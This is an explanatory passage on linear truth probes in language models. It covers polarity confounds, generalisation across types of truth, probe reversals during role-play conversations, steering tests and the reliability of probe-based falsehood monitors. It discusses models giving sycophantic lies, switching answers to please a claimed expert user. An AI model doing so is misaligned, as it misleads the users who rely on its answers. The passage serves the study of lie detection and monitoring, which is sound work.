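*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation that involves two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

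h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average activation for statements of that sort, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

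In these examples, the last column shows whether the city and the country belong together. For affirmative statements it is identical to the truth column, so a probe trained on only the first two rows could use either t_G or t_P. If it relies on t_P, it will misclassify every negated statement.

This is almost exactly what happens in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a separate probe at each of the model's 32 layers on statements about cities. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes' AUROC was nearly 1 on affirmative statements and nearly 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers,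 probes trained in the same way did well on both.

At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 they accounted for about a third each, and by the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. The early layers may therefore contain the association between the city and the country, which the model only later combines with the word "not". A researcher who tested only affirmative statements at layer 7 would get nearly perfect accuracy from a probe that wasn't detecting truth.

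### How far truth directions generalise

More recent studies have trained probes on both kinds of statement and tested them much more widely. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covers five types of truth: empirical facts, definitions, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgments. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, linear probes trained on one type scored above 0.95 on that type and also did well on the other four, which is a strong result by the standard of uniformity.

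However, the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues first asked the model a science question and treated its answer as its true belief. Then they asked again, adding that the user was an expert in the field and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, and compared these lies with cases in which the model kept its original answer.

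The label "lie" is correct only if the model still believed its first answer. A person might reasonably change her mind on hearing that a mathematician disagrees with her, and perhaps the model did too. If so, a probe for belief should not detect a lie. The poor score could therefore mean either that the probe missed the model's belief or that the model no longer held the belief the researchers attributed to it.

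A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that the activations contain many truth directions that vary in how general they are, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. They also found that chat training makes sycophancy harder for an ordinary truth probe to detect. Probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

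Truth also becomes harder to find when the model has to work it out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. The study didn't examine the model's own answers, so we can't tell from these results whether the model could use this information.

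The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt. For simple facts, the direction found when the model was only given a statement was nearly perpendicular to the one found when the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct. At some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse when it was added.

Angles between probes can mislead. Suppose an activation has two independent entries, h₁ with a standard deviation of 10 and h₂ with a standard deviation of 0.1. One probe computes h₁ + 3h₂ and another computes h₁ − 3h₂. Their weight vectors, (1, 3) and (1, −3), have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. But h₂ varies so little that the two scores have a correlation of 0.998. Ying and colleagues therefore compared probes with a measure that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. It explained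 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset did on another, whereas ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction may also stop matching the facts during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions paired with each possible answer and trained a probe to tell the factual answer from the other one. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe's classifications reversed too. Perhaps the probe had been tracking the appropriate answer, which in ordinary conversations is usually the factual one.

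They then trained the probe on examples both with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that its direction had to work in both cases. Some of this new probe's classifications still reversed during longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. By the end of each, the probe tended to classify false answers about the conversation's topic as factual, while its classifications of basic scientific facts stayed roughly the same.

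The reversal also occurred when the researchers gave the model a script that another model had written, so it may not mean that the conversation changed the model's beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation calls for. In Chalmers's terms, it might be supposing that the claims are true without believing them, as an actor does on stage. The effect was much weaker when the text was presented explicitly as science fiction, so if the model is supposing something, it doesn't do so equally for every fiction it is given.

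Researchers cannot distinguish belief from role-play with a probe alone. They would need to know what else the model does with the claim, for example whether it still relies on the claim in a task where the role is irrelevant. They also have no agreed standard for how stable a belief must be. Herrmann and Levinstein consider adding a stability requirement but leave the question open.

### Whether models use truth directions

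Marks and Tegmark were among the first to test truth directions by intervention. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, edited its activations along a mass-mean direction, and checked how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. Later interventions by Ravfogel and colleagues on Llama-3-8B and by Tiwari and colleagues on Gemma support the view that models use some of the information truth probes detect.

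But a direction that generalises well may not be one the model uses. Ying and colleagues compared directions that separate true from false statements in every domain with directions that do so in only one. Steering along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. They suggest that the general direction, though encoded in the activations, may play no part in producing truthful answers.

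The earlier probes, (1, 3) and (1, −3), are almost interchangeable as classifiers but not as steering vectors. Adding the first raises h₂ by 3, thirty times its standard deviation, and adding the second lowers it by the same amount. If later layers are sensitive to h₂, the two vectors could have opposite effects on the output.

An intervention can also seem to work because it makes many words more or less likely. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes controlling for this by comparing its effect on correct words with its effect on random words. If steering raises the log-probability of the correct words by 0.8 and that of random words by 0.5, only the difference of 0.3 counts as specific to truth.

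The effect of steering can also depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. A researcher who finds that a vector makes a model more truthful in a short test can't assume it will still do so after an hour of role-play.

Most of these experiments add something to the activation, whereas Harding's test of use requires removing information while leaving other properties intact. Her test of misrepresentation requires correcting the model's own mistakes. The evidence that models carry general information about truth is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how they use it.

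### Detecting falsehood without reading beliefs

A probe can detect false statements without revealing what the model believes. In the trained toy network, a false statement normally produces the activation (−1, −1, 0), and the network outputs the first entry. Suppose a fault changes the sign of the first entry for one false statement, giving (1, −1, 0). The network then outputs +1, for "true", but a probe on the second entry still correctly classifies the statement as false.

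By Harding's test, the network misrepresented the statement, because the only entry it uses has the value for "true", and changing that entry to −1 would correct the answer. The probe classified the statement correctly, but somebody who took its output as a readout of the network's belief might wrongly conclude that the network knew the truth and was lying.

Such a probe can still be useful. The probes that Prasad and colleagues used to reduce false claims only needed to be right often enough, whatever Gemma believed. A developer who wants a monitor should ask how reliable the probe is in the conditions where she will use it.

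High scores on a balanced test can overstate how reliable a probe is. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction to Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations along with their negations, and applied it unchanged in each of the study's 15 models. Scores on new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But with a cut-off strict enough to limit false positives to 1%, the direction found only half of the positive cases in the median model.

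Suppose a falsehood detector had those rates, and 10 of a model's 1,000 statements were false. The detector would flag 5 of the false statements and about 10 of the 990 true ones, so two thirds of its alerts would be mistaken. That might be acceptable if each alert only prompts the model to check a fact, but not if the developer treats each one as proof of a lie.

Whether a model uses the information that a probe reads matters even to someone who only wants a monitor. Further training tends to preserve information the model uses, but not information it doesn't use. A probe that reads unused information may therefore stop working after an update, even if the model's answers are as good as before.

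### What each result supports

The following results are in order of strength, and each supports a stronger claim about the model than the one before it.

1. A failed probe shows that this type of classifier, with this training data, could not recover the label from this layer and token position. The information may be elsewhere or in a different format. Failures at many layers and with several types of probe make it more likely that the information is absent, but they don't prove it.

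2. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the label, or about something that accompanied the label in the data. A control task helps to rule out the possibility that the probe merely memorised the answers. This is enough to justify using the probe on similar inputs, but not to say that the model believes anything.

3. A probe that generalises to new topics, to negation and to rephrased sentences rules out many of the alternative labels, such as whether a city and a country belong together. It goes some way towards meeting the standards of accuracy, coherence and uniformity. We can then say that the model carries fairly general information about which statements are true. Decoding alone can't establish more than this.

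4. If removing the information makes the model's answers worse in the expected way, and correcting it repairs some of the model's mistakes, the model uses the information and can misrepresent the facts. On a theory that requires only information and use, this is good evidence that the model represents truth, or something very close to it. It becomes reasonable to speak of a belief if the same edits also change the model's inferences and choices, as in the example of the umbrella. An accusation of lying needs evidence of this kind at least, along with evidence that the model's answer departs from what it represents as true.

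5. If researchers can also trace the direction to particular later components, and show that training fitted those components and the earlier layers to each other, they have identified a producer and a consumer. This is what Millikan's theory requires. They would still have to establish whether the components succeeded in training because the statements were true or because the statements matched what texts usually say. Makelov and colleagues had no evidence about training for the name-order signal in GPT-2, and Ravfogel and colleagues followed a truth signal through training only in small transformers. Neither result provides all of this evidence for truth in a full-sized language model.
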